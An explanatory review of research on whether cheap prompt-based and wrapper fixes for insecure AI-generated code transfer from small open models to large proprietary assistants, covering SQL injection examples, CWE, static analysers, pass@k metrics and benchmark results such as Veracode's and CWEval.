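# Whether Cheap Fixes for Insecure AI-Generated Code Carry Over from Small Open Models to Large Proprietary Systems

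## Insecure code suggestions and the cheap fixes for them

Large language models write code by producing lines that are likely to follow a comment, a half-finished function or a request in plain English. Developers use them through GitHub Copilot, which suggests code inside an editor, and similar products, and through chat assistants and agents that edit whole projects. The code often works, but it also often contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker read or change data or take over a machine.

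Some proposed remedies take little effort: adding a sentence to the prompt to request secure code, warning the model about the likely flaw, or running a small program that checks the answer and sends it back for repair. These lightweight mitigations work only through the prompt or a program around the model, without retraining it. Much of the early evidence for them comes from models that are now retired or from small open models, which anyone can download and which have fewer than about 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most developers, however, use large proprietary systems, which they can reach only through a product or a programming interface (API). If a lightweight mitigation halves the vulnerable code from an open model with 7 billion parameters, what should the user of a large commercial assistant expect from it?

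### A vulnerable completion and its secure version

Suppose a developer wants a function that looks up a user's items by name. A model might complete it like this:

```python
def find_items(cur, owner, name):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + owner
             + "' AND itemname = '" + name + "'")
    cur.execute(query)
    return cur.fetchall()
```

The function builds a command in SQL, the standard language for databases, by joining fixed text to whatever the user typed. With an ordinary name it works, and it would pass an ordinary test. MITRE's *CWE-89*, which gives the same example in another programming language, shows what happens when a user called wiley types `name' OR 'a'='a` into the search box. The quotation mark after "name" ends the text field early and the rest becomes part of the command:

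```sql
SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'name' OR 'a'='a';
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, and `'a'='a'` is always true, so the database returns every item of every owner. The secure version is no longer than the first:

```python
def find_items(cur, owner, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?"
    cur.execute(query, (owner, name))
    return cur.fetchall()
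```

The question marks are placeholders. The program passes the command and the values to the database separately, so a quotation mark in the input is treated as ordinary text. Programmers call this well-known technique a parameterised query. In *Extract placeholders howto from sqlite3 tutorial*, a change to Python's documentation, Aasland, Gerlach and Melotti (2022) tell readers always to use placeholders instead of string formatting.

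The flaw in the first version is SQL injection, listed as CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's *CWE List Version 4.20* has 944 entries. SQL injection ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*. Each entry describes a type of mistake rather than a flaw in a particular program, so a researcher can write a task that invites CWE-89 and then check the answers for it.

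A static analyser can do the checking by looking for weaknesses in source code without running it. Bandit, an analyser for Python, covers this case with its rule *B608*, which searches for SQL-like strings involved in string building and labels each finding CWE-89. It marks the finding as low confidence, or medium if the string goes straight into the call that executes the command. CodeQL, the analyser that appears most often in this literature, is more elaborate. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* describes it as a way to query code as though it were data, so a query can check, for instance, whether text from a web request ever reaches a database command. Both kinds of tool miss real flaws and report false ones.

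### The 2021 Copilot study

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, used the catalogue and CodeQL to examine GitHub Copilot shortly after its release as a technical preview. They wrote 89 scenarios, each a short unfinished program in which a naive completion could easily contain one particular weakness. One scenario called for a function that removes an email address from a subscription database. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions per scenario, discarded those that would not compile, and checked the rest with CodeQL, or by hand where CodeQL could not judge the weakness. They found roughly 40% of the remaining 1,689 programs vulnerable.

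The rate varied around that average by programming language and type of flaw. In the main set of scenarios, half of the C programs and 38% of the Python programs were vulnerable. Cross-site scripting, where a web page displays a visitor's input without cleaning it, appeared in 19% of the programs that could have contained it. Path traversal, where a visitor can reach files outside the permitted folder, appeared in 60%.

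Pearce and colleagues chose tasks that invite mistakes, so the 40% is not the share of all Copilot code that was insecure. In other respects they counted cautiously. They checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted, and they counted a completion as safe if it built an unsafe query but never sent it to the database. They did not check whether the programs did what the prompt asked. The version of Copilot they tested, built on OpenAI's early Codex models, is long gone, so the figure is best treated as historical.

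In an early trial of a cheap fix, Pearce and colleagues also took one SQL task and changed one detail of the prompt at a time. With the original prompt, 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable. With "in a secure manner" added at the start of the comment, 10 of 25 were vulnerable, and with a comment saying that someone had already fixed an SQL injection flaw, 12 of 25 were. The neighbouring code mattered far more than either phrase. None of 18 completions was vulnerable when a secure database function was placed above the task, while 17 of 18 were when the function was insecure.

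Samples of 25 are too small to show that the request for security did harm, but they give no sign that it helped. This may be because Copilot at that time continued a file in the style of whatever came before, so secure code led to more secure code, while a request in a comment was just more text to continue. Developers trained later models to follow instructions, so the same request could well have a different effect on them. The success or failure of a fix on one kind of model is therefore weak evidence about how it would work on another.

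### Where a fix can act

Every fix has to enter the process somewhere, and the point of entry largely decides who can use it.

| Where the fix acts | Typical form | What the user must control | Possible on a proprietary system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | A reminder to write secure code, or a hint that names a likely weakness | The wording of the request | Yes |
| The model's weights or decoding | Further training on secure code, or a change to the model's internal signals or its choice of the next word | The weights, or the model's internal values while it runs | No, unless the vendor offers it |
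| The finished output | A wrapper: a program that checks the code and may reject it or return it for repair | The output, and a place to run the checker | Yes |
| The agent's instructions | Standing security rules that a coding agent reads as it works | The project's files or the agent's settings | Usually, alongside the vendor's own hidden instructions |

In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) tested a prompt fix, which tries to prevent flaws, and a wrapper, which deals with them after the code is written. For the prompt fix, they asked a model to list five weaknesses likely to arise in a task, then gave it the task again with the list attached. For the wrapper, they ran CodeQL on the finished code and sent the model each weakness's name and line number, with a request to fix it. Neither procedure requires access to the model's internals, so they could run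 both procedures on open models and on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Other fixes change a model's weights or its decoding. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the model's training on chosen examples, such as real corrections of vulnerable code. Decoding is the step at which the model turns its calculations into words one at a time, and developers can intervene there without retraining. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) reports that models' internal representations distinguish secure from vulnerable code much better than the models do when asked directly. The method uses those representations to build correction vectors, lists of numbers that steer the model away from vulnerable code as it writes. Vectors from one model often improved the code of another, including variants of the open Qwen-2.5. This is a limited form of transfer, because it requires models whose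 internals the user can alter, and customers of commercial assistants cannot do that.

That customer can realistically use only fixes that work through text input and code output. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) presents BRACE, a method designed with this limit in mind. A language model analyses the security risks of a task in advance, and the same analysis can be reused for several target models. BRACE needs no training and no access to the target model's internals. The evaluation included six commercial models, all reached through public APIs.

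The coding agent has its own row because it reads files, runs commands and edits a project over many steps, and an instruction has to keep working throughout. A rule that the agent reads at the start must still affect the code it writes thirty edits later, when it is trying to fix a failing test.

Even when a fix can be applied to a proprietary system, it may not be the same fix, because the same sentence about security can reach the model with quite different text around it. With a downloaded model, the researcher controls every word the model receives. A commercial product may add its own instructions and choose which of the user's files to include. Pearce and colleagues noted that Copilot uploaded some of the developer's lines and that GitHub did not disclose which.

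### Why researchers test small open models

Cost is the most obvious reason to test fixes on small open models. An experiment may need thousands of completions, with and without the fix, for each model and language. *Decalage* (2026), a study of models with at most 3 billion parameters, notes that such models run comfortably on a laptop's graphics processor and cost little per call. They are also interesting in their own right because they keep code on the owner's premises, and a hospital or a bank may be unwilling to send its source code to a vendor. *The Language of Security* (2026) gives similar reasons for using open models in industry, namely privacy, control over deployment, cost and reproducibility.

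Reproducibility deserves more weight than it usually gets, because a commercial service can change overnight, while a downloaded model file will be the same in five years. Pearce and colleagues had to request Copilot's suggestions by hand, under limits on the number of queries, and could not see the default settings that affected the output. They archived every suggestion because they expected the product to change. Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023) repeated the Python part of the study on a newer Copilot in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* and found a lower rate of insecure suggestions, but they could not determine which version the original study had used.

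Some vendors now offer dated versions of their models. Yan and colleagues used such versions, and for writing and repairing code they set every model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. Both choices make comparisons between open and proprietary models much cleaner. The vendor can still withdraw a dated version, though, and outside researchers don't get the weights, so they have to use open models to develop any fix that works on a model's internals.

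Small open models are convenient to test, but the results are harder to apply to large proprietary systems. Yan and colleagues stress that "open" and "small" are separate properties, and some open models are very large. A 7-billion-parameter open model and a commercial assistant also differ in their training data, in how well they follow instructions, and in whatever the vendor has added around the model. Of the eight models in that study, only the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama differ from each other in size alone, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o. If a fix does better or worse on the commercial model, size is only one of the possible explanations.

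### What "it transfers" can mean

Saying that a fix transfers from small models to large ones can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

In the weakest sense, a fix carries over if the large model produces fewer vulnerable programs with it than without it. This may be all that matters to a developer deciding whether to add a free one-sentence fix to a prompt.

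A stronger claim is that the fix helps by as much. "Halves" is a relative measure. If the small model goes from 40 vulnerable programs in a hundred to 20, and the large one from 10 to 5, the fix has halved both rates but removed four times as many vulnerable programs in the first case. Real gains are rarely so regular even in relative terms. When Yan and colleagues had models warn themselves of likely weaknesses, the average improvement across models was 1.9%, while GPT-4o improved by 12.4%. The smaller models ranged from modest gains to slight losses. Anyone who had tried the method only on small models might have dropped it, and would have been wrong about GPT-4o. (GPT-4o also had one of the higher vulnerability rates to begin with on two of the three test sets, so it had more room to improve.)

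The third claim is that the fix that works best on small models also works best on large ones, which matters to a team that has time to adopt only one and must choose it from published results. In an invented example, a small model and a large one each produce 40 vulnerable programs in a hundred. On the small model, a general reminder reduces this to 20 and a hint that names the weakness reduces it to 25. On the large one, the reminder reduces it to 30 and the hint to 15. Both fixes help both models, but a team that chose the reminder for the large model because of the small model's results would get twice as many vulnerable programs as it would with the hint. Yan and colleagues found a milder difference in their repair experiments, where adding a detailed explanation to each CodeQL finding helped most with models that were better at following instructions. Whether the explanation is worth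 adding therefore depends on the model.

The claims also need different tests. A before-and-after comparison on one large model can show that a fix helps it. To show that the fix helps a large model as much as a small one, researchers have to give both models the same tasks and security tests. To show that it is still the best choice, they have to do this for several fixes. Experiments of this last kind are scarce. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reports a lack of comprehensive comparisons of mitigation strategies across different models and programming languages.

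## How a security gain is measured and compared across models

Comparing a fix on two models requires scoring each model with and without the fix. Researchers use several scoring methods, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same programs.

### What the rates count

The vulnerability rate is the share of generated programs in which a stated test finds at least one vulnerability. The test has to be stated because CodeQL, another analyser and a human reviewer can give very different rates for the same programs. The rate also depends on which programs are counted. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), a study of C and C++ code, CodeQL could analyse only the files that compiled. If a fix makes more programs fail to compile, those programs drop out of the calculation, and the rate can fall even though no vulnerability has been fixed. *RealSec-bench* (2026), which tests five models on code from real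 projects, reports that general security guidelines often led to compilation failures.

Whether the code works is a separate matter, and the standard measure for it is pass@k. A functional test runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the results. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the functional tests for its task. To estimate it, researchers generate n programs for a task, count the c programs that pass, and compute

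```text
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n all fail. The researchers then average the result over all tasks. If 3 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 30%, while pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. With k = 1 the formula reduces to the share of programs that work, which suits a developer who accepts the first suggestion.

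The secure-and-correct rate is the share of generated programs that pass both the functional tests and the security tests. Papers call it by names such as Secure-Pass@1 and sec_pass@1, and the same formula applies if c counts only the programs that pass both. A high value at k = 5 is of little use here, because a developer who has five programs, one of them secure, still has to identify the secure one.

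These rates don't show what happened to individual tasks, so researchers compare each task's outcome with and without the fix. An improvement is a task whose program was vulnerable without the fix and secure with it, and a regression is the reverse. The net gain is improvements minus regressions. A fix with 20 improvements and 5 regressions in 100 tasks has a net gain of 15, but so does one with 45 improvements and 30 regressions, which a team might reasonably refuse. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) recommends reporting both counts when a model revises its code over several rounds. A model can write a different program each time, so some changes in both directions happen by chance, and running it twice without the fix shows how many.

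### Higher security scores and less working code

Suppose a model writes 100 programs without a fix and 100 with it. The number that an analyser finds clean rises from 60 to 85. Meanwhile the number that work falls from 50 to 30, and the number that are both working and secure falls from 20 to 18. If "secure" here means clean under the analyser, the programs divide up like this:

| | Without the fix | With the fix |
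|---|---|---|
| Clean and working | 20 | 18 |
| Clean but broken | 40 | 67 |
| Flagged but working | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged and broken | 10 | 3 |

Broken programs account for all of the drop in the vulnerability rate from 40% to 15%. The fix is still useful because it reduces the number of programs that work but are vulnerable, which are the ones most likely to end up in a product, from 30 to 12. A developer who throws away broken programs and tries again would end up with secure code 60% of the time instead of 40%, but would need more attempts.

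*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026) found a similar pattern in published fixes. Earlier evaluations had mostly measured security on one set of tasks and functionality on another, so a program could count as secure without anyone checking that it worked. Dai and colleagues measured both on the same programs for four methods. SVEN and SafeCoder fine-tune the model. CodeGuard+ changes the decoding and adds security advice to the prompt. In PromSec, Bandit scans the code for flaws, a separate neural network edits the code, and the model turns the edited code into a new prompt. This cycle repeats until Bandit finds no flaws.

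They applied these methods to five small open models. Only PromSec works without access to a model's internals, so they could also try it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. The tasks were all in Python, with 1,140 from BigCodeBench and 1,201 from SecCodePLT+. For the SecCodePLT+ tasks, they had a language model write functional tests based on known solutions. A program counted as secure only if the analysers CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer all found no security problems in it.

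Most of the methods failed to raise the secure-and-correct rate, and many lowered it. On BigCodeBench, PromSec cut it by more than half for two of the open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. CodeGuard+ raised it for CodeLlama and Mistral, but had an advantage because Dai and colleagues chose its security advice based on the weaknesses that the analysers had already found in each model's unaided code. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), an independent audit of SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, also found far lower scores when the code also had to work.

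Dai and colleagues inspected by hand the DeepSeek-Coder programs from BigCodeBench that worked but were vulnerable without a fix, and that lost the vulnerability but stopped working with one. PromSec produced 63 such programs, and the vulnerable code was missing from 58 of them. The same was true of 52 of 69 for SVEN, 21 of 31 for CodeGuard+ and 12 of 20 for SafeCoder. In one case, CodeGuard+ reduced a function for creating files of random digits to little more than its imports and opening line. A few other programs were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over.

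These counts cover one model and only the programs that stopped working, so they do not show what share of all earlier gains came from deleted code. That share could still be large, because the 63 programs were 43% of those that worked but were vulnerable before PromSec.

The methods also made some secure programs vulnerable. On average, this happened to about 4% of the programs that were secure without a fix on BigCodeBench and about 7% on SecCodePLT+. For instance, Qwen2.5-Coder copied a spreadsheet safely with a library function, but with CodeGuard+ it put the file names into a system command, which could let an attacker run other commands by choosing a malicious file name.

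PromSec's effects on small open models and proprietary ones can be compared directly, because an earlier version of the study, *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (2025), lists the paired outcomes for each model. On BigCodeBench, PromSec broke between 56% and 77% of the working and secure programs written by the four open models, compared with 31% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's and 17% of GPT-4o's. The difference was much smaller on SecCodePLT+, where it broke 27% to 50% for the open models, 24% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 29% for GPT-4o, though these percentages are based on only a few dozen programs per model.

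PromSec did less damage to GPT-4o, but it did not measurably help the model on BigCodeBench. The share of GPT-4o's programs that worked fell from 60% to 46%, and its secure-and-correct rate slipped from 37.7% to 35.6%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Dai and colleagues also devised a more lenient score, SAFE, because a program that fails one test may need only a small repair. A vulnerable program scores 0, and a secure one that passes a share p of its functional tests scores (e^p − 1)/(e − 1), so passing half the tests earns about 0.38. GPT-4o's SAFE score hardly changed, going from 0.479 to 0.477.

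### How often the analysers are right

All these figures depend on the three analysers, whose results differed widely. CodeQL rated nearly every program secure, with or without a fix, while Bearer and Bandit gave scores about 25% lower for most models on BigCodeBench. Dai and colleagues checked a small sample by hand and found 21 vulnerable programs, of which CodeQL missed 19, Bandit 18 and Bearer 12. Language models used as judges made the opposite error of flagging secure programs as vulnerable, and one of them, Llama 3.3, flagged every program in the sample.

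*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reports a larger comparison, based on 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o wrote for 108 tasks. The prompt told GPT-4o to criticise and revise its own code. One reviewer checked every program for the weakness its task was designed to elicit. A second reviewer independently checked one program per task, and the two agreed closely. The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure. Semgrep, another widely used analyser, passed 60%, and CodeQL passed 80%.

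Semgrep's excellent-looking total is largely a coincidence. Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that a tool flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Flagged by both | 30% | 76% |

From these figures, Semgrep missed roughly 190 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged about 200 secure ones, so the errors cancelled out in the total. (A program that the reviewers called secure could still contain some other weakness, since they looked only for the intended one.)

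Errors on this scale also distort the measured effect of a fix. If v is the true vulnerability rate, r the tool's recall and f the share of secure programs it wrongly flags, then

```text
measured rate   = r × v + f × (1 − v)
measured change = (r − f) × true change
```

provided that r and f stay the same when the fix is applied. By this arithmetic, f in Firouzi and Ghafari's sample is about 31% for Semgrep and 11% for CodeQL, so r − f is about 0.23 for both. A fix that truly lowered the vulnerability rate by 30 points would appear to lower it by about 7.

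The proviso that recall stays constant is also a weak point. A fix may teach a model to avoid the patterns an analyser recognises but leave other flaws in place. The analyser's recall then drops, and the gain looks larger than it is. This risk is greatest when the same analyser both drives a repair loop and scores the result. A tool's recall may also differ between a large model's code and a small one's.

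Analysers are more accurate when their rules fit the tasks, so a CodeQL score is more reliable on a benchmark with tailored rules than on general programming tasks. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used CodeQL with 41 rules, 12 of them written specifically for the test scenarios. Manual inspection of 40 programs found only one false alarm and two missed vulnerabilities.

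### Tests that carry out an attack

A researcher can run the program and attack it instead of searching the code for suspicious patterns. For the `find_items` function of the previous section, a test would fill a database with the items of two owners, request wiley's items with the search text `name' OR 'a'='a`, and check whether the other owner's items come back. The version that joins strings fails this test, and the version with placeholders passes. The test doesn't depend on how the function is implemented, so it also works on code that no analyser has a rule for.

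Security tests can find far more insecure programs than static analysers do. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 62% and 87% of the working programs on one benchmark, SecEvalPlus, failed at least one security test, while analysers flagged 4.2% to 5.6%. On BaxBench, a benchmark of complete web-application backends, the analyser Semgrep flagged 32.4% of the exploitable programs written by one recent DeepSeek model.

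An attack test can also be faulty, so its makers have to try it on code they know to be secure or insecure. For each task in *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024), annotators prepared a secure and an insecure solution and revised them until the secure one passed every test and the insecure one failed at least one security test. *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) automated the process for web backends. A language model writes each attack, and the system keeps it only if it succeeds against a vulnerable version of a program and fails against a patched one. The researchers inspected 71 of these attacks and found one unsound. However, they excluded attacks that try to exhaust a server's resources, because these often penalised programs over limits that the task didn't specify.

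A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw, but a failed one shows only that that attack did not work. The secure-and-correct rate from such tests is therefore an upper bound, and it can be loose. When von Arx and colleagues ran their new attacks on programs written for BaxBench, they marked more than twice as many programs insecure as the original expert-written attacks had. Yet among the 2,227 working programs, the new attacks missed 164 insecure ones that the original attacks had caught, mostly because the new tests did not check for passwords stored as plain text.

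The ranking of models seems more stable than the rates. von Arx and colleagues used different language models to build two sets of 40 scenarios, and the rank correlation between models' results on the two sets was above 0.9. This is reassuring for choosing between models, but it provides little evidence about whether a fix helps one model more than another, which depends on the size of each gain.

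### Comparing the gain on two models

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the gains reported for different methods are not comparable, because the studies use different tasks and analysers. Even when the tasks and tests are the same, researchers comparing models still have to choose a scale.

Suppose a fix lowers a small model's vulnerability rate from 60% to 30% and a large model's from 20% to 10%. Both rates fall by half, but the absolute reduction is 30 percentage points for the small model and 10 for the large one. Many statistical models instead use odds, the number of vulnerable programs divided by the number of secure ones. The fix cuts the small model's odds by 71% and the large model's by 56%. Of these three measures, only the relative reduction in vulnerability rate shows the fix working equally well on both models. For a developer deciding whether a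 fix is worth the effort, the absolute reduction is probably the most useful measure, as long as it is reported with the starting rate.

The starting rate matters because a vulnerability rate cannot fall below zero. If a large model writes 5 vulnerable programs in a hundred, no fix can remove more than five. An imperfect analyser raises the practical floor, because it may still flag secure programs after a perfect fix. Near the floor, a tiny gain could mean either that the fix does not suit the model or that there was almost no room to improve, and the score alone does not show which. CodeQL's results for GPT-4o on BigCodeBench show this floor effect. It found 99% of the programs clean both before and after PromSec, whereas Bearer's figure rose from 64% to 69%. Very difficult tasks cause a similar problem for the secure-and-correct rate. On SecCodePLT+, only 4% of GPT-4o's programs were secure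 and correct before any fix, so even a harmful fix could lower the rate by at most four percentage points.

A claim that a fix helps a large model as much as a small one is a claim about the difference between two differences:

```text
(small model's rate before − after) − (large model's rate before − after)
```

If the difference between the two models' gains is near zero, the absolute gain carried over in full. Measuring this difference takes many more tasks than measuring either gain, because the estimate contains the random error of four rates rather than two and the difference is often smaller than either gain. If a fix lowers the small model's rate of insecure code from 60% to 45% and the large model's from 20% to 10%, around 100 tasks are enough to distinguish either gain from zero with 95% confidence. The gains differ by only 5 points, and distinguishing that difference from zero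 takes about 1,100 tasks for each model. These are minimums, because a study of that size would still miss the effect about half the time. The figures are for independent results, and comparing outcomes task by task can reduce them somewhat.

With PromSec, the secure-and-correct rate on BigCodeBench fell by 7.7 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and by 2.1 points for GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues tested each model separately and found only the larger drop statistically significant. These separate tests do not show that PromSec affects the two models differently. The same rough calculation puts the difference between the drops at 5.6 points, give or take 5.4, so even 1,140 tasks are barely enough to detect it.

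## How small and large models differ before any fix is applied

Large models often write vulnerable code when the prompt doesn't mention security, so their users still need fixes. Size alone makes little difference to the average rate of vulnerable code. The vendor, the model's generation and the type of weakness matter a good deal more.

### Veracode's comparison by size

Veracode, which sells software-security tools, has run the broadest comparison, giving the same 80 programming tasks to more than 100 models. Each task is a function with part of its body missing and a comment describing the missing part. For example, one comment asks for a database lookup by user id, which a model can write securely with placeholders or insecurely by joining strings. The tasks target SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography and log injection, in which an attacker's input forges entries in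 a program's log. Each weakness has five tasks in each of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python), and the prompts do not mention security. Veracode's own static analyser judges the code, and the security pass rate is the share of tasks in which the model wrote the secure version.

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives a mean pass rate of 53.3% for models with more than 100 billion parameters, 51.3% for those with 20 to 100 billion, and 51.1% for those with fewer than 20 billion. The gap between the largest and smallest classes is less than two tasks out of 80. Small models started with the lowest scores and have improved fastest. Vendors seldom disclose the size of proprietary models, so the size classes are most reliable for open ones.

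Veracode has a commercial interest in showing that AI-generated code needs checking, and it assessed the code with its own product. It chose the four weaknesses partly because its analyser handles them accurately. It ran no functional tests, but it checked a small subset by hand and found that code very rarely counted as secure only because it failed to do the task. These are reasons for caution about the 51% to 53% figures, but they matter less when comparing model sizes, since Veracode used the same analyser for every model.

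The choice of weaknesses is a bigger problem for that comparison. Models passed 87% of the cryptography tasks and 83% of the SQL tasks, but only 15% of those on cross-site scripting and 12% of those on log injection. A model that always avoided the first two flaws and always made the last two would score exactly 50%, and many models score close to that. Because models pass most tasks in one half of the test and fail most in the other, a real effect of size would be hard to detect.

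### The exception among reasoning models

The October 2025 update of Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) lists 20 recent models, and only OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini (72%) and GPT-5 (70%) scored 70% or higher. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-5-chat, the version without reasoning, scored 52%. Veracode suggests that reasoning may work like an internal code review, or that OpenAI may have trained these models on security tasks, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

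Reasoning alone is not enough, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons and scored 59%. OpenAI's next releases, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, did not build on the gain. They scored within the margin of error of the older GPT-4.1, according to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). GPT-5.5 led the summer 2026 results with 68%. Across models in the 2026 report, those with reasoning averaged 56% and those without it averaged 51%.

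The October list also has two pairs of open models that differ mainly in size. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 57% with 20 billion parameters and 65% with 120 billion, while Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder scored 50% at both 30 billion and 480 billion. A score based on 80 tasks is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, even if the tasks are independent, so the gpt-oss difference and GPT-5 Mini's small lead over GPT-5 may both be due to chance.

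### Working code improves faster than secure code

Veracode's test cannot show whether any security gain in larger or newer models is only a by-product of writing better code in general. In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues ran both functional and security tests on the same programs from 12 models. The models were four successive versions each of GPT, Llama and Claude Sonnet, ending with GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Scout and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They used CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short functions in five languages that covers 31 weaknesses and tests security by attacking the programs.

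Each model wrote ten programs per task. The share of tasks with at least one working program levelled off at around 90% or a little higher for all three model families. The share with at least one program that was both working and secure was lower, at 81.5% for GPT-5.2, 75% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and about 64% for Llama 4 Scout. On 10%, 17.7% and 25.2% of tasks respectively, the model wrote a working program in ten attempts but none that was also secure.

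Cannavale and colleagues call the proprietary families' progress marginal, at about 5 points. That figure fits the first step in each family, but from the first version to the last, the gap between the two scores narrowed by about 22 points for GPT and 13 for Claude, so "not safer" is too strong for these two families. The gap did not change significantly for Llama.

Cannavale and colleagues compared generations and vendors rather than sizes, and Llama was their only open family. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 32 models from seven families, five of them open, and 100 programs per task. All five open families narrowed the gap between working code and secure code. Among the newest flagships, the share of programs that worked but were insecure at a single attempt ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for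 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the worst was proprietary. The contrast that Cannavale and colleagues found between open and proprietary models seems to have come mostly from Llama.

### Flagship and compact models of one family

Santos de Moura and colleagues also compared flagships with compact models from the same vendors. This is the cleanest evidence on size, because models from one vendor usually have more in common than models from different vendors. Five of the pairs have published sizes. The last column gives the compact model's share of working but insecure programs minus the flagship's, at a single attempt.

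| Family | Compact model | Flagship | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 30 billion | 235 billion | +1.0 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 30 billion | 480 billion | −2.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27 billion | 397 billion | −0.4 |
| GLM 4.7 | 30 billion | 355 billion | +1.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion | +5.9 |

Only the DeepSeek difference is statistically significant. Among the six proprietary pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did significantly worse than their flagships, by 8 and 6 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash did 5 points better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it is six months newer. Most pairs of compact and flagship models do not differ measurably, but when they do, the compact model is usually worse.

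A compact model can score close to its larger counterpart on this measure and still be weaker. GLM 4.7 Flash wrote fewer working programs and fewer secure ones than GLM 4.7, and the two shortfalls cancelled out. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote working code almost as often as its flagship but secure code less often. Of the two cheaper models, only DeepSeek V4 Flash has a weakness specific to security.

Allowing more attempts changed the result for the first Qwen pair. With 50 attempts, the share of tasks on which the model produced a working solution but no secure one was about 10 percentage points higher for the 30-billion-parameter model than for its flagship. This matters for fixes that ask for repeated attempts, because they work only if the model can write a secure version at all.

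The smallest model of known size in the study has 27 billion parameters, which is above Veracode's limit for small models. Researchers have developed many of the fixes on models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Veracode's averages are the broadest evidence here for models of that size, but its test is poorly suited to detecting an effect of size.

### Different models make different mistakes

Two models with similar overall vulnerability rates may still need different fixes. Cannavale and colleagues found that nearly all of the working programs the Llama models wrote for the cross-site scripting tasks were vulnerable, while none of GPT-5.2's were. On the tasks testing for out-of-bounds reads, where a program reads memory beyond the end of its data, GPT-5.2 failed every time and the Llama models never did. Cannavale and colleagues attribute this to the newer models' more ambitious low-level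 code in C and C++. Santos de Moura and colleagues found the same weakness getting worse in OpenAI's newest models. A warning based on a small model's mistakes could therefore list flaws that a larger model already avoids and omit the ones it introduces.

Almost every model in both studies failed on log injection, usually by writing the user's text into the log without removing line breaks. Veracode says models do poorly on log injection and cross-site scripting because their architecture prevents them from tracing where data came from when they are given only one function. That cannot fully explain the cross-site scripting results, because OpenAI's newest flagship avoided the flaw completely on CWEval, which also consists of single functions. Log injection may be a better test of whether a fix works equally well on small and large models, since nearly all of them do similarly badly on it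 before any fix.

### Vague requests

The benchmarks so far use clear requests, but developers often write vague ones. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, tested how security changes as the request gets worse. They wrote 165 Python tasks covering 33 weaknesses and phrased each at four levels of quality. The best version reads like an expert engineer's work and specifies everything needed. The next leaves out a few details, the third is ambiguous in several places, and the worst, which a novice might write, has large omissions and contradictory requirements. None mentions security, and all four are of similar length.

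To check the grading, reviewers looked in each request for the objective, input, output, core logic and expected behaviour. They scored each for clarity and recorded omissions and contradictions. They judged that 96% of the requests fit their intended level. The paper also gives figures for agreement between reviewers, but a note describes them as placeholders, so the reliability of the grading is unconfirmed.

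Wang and colleagues tested ten models, six open and four proprietary, and counted vulnerabilities only in code that met its functional requirements. The vulnerability rate for access control rose from 14% with the best requests to 50% with the worst, and the rate for handling errors and exceptional conditions rose from 23% to 59%. For injection flaws, it stayed at about 31%. They suggest that a vague request makes the model guess, and the simplest guess often leaves out a check. Injection flaws can come from joining strings, which is an easy choice even when the request is clear.

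Among the six open models, size had no clear relation to vulnerability when requests were good, but larger models tended to produce more vulnerable code when requests were poor. Wang and colleagues warn against reading this as an effect of size, because the models also differ in architecture, training data and alignment (the training that shapes how a model responds to users).

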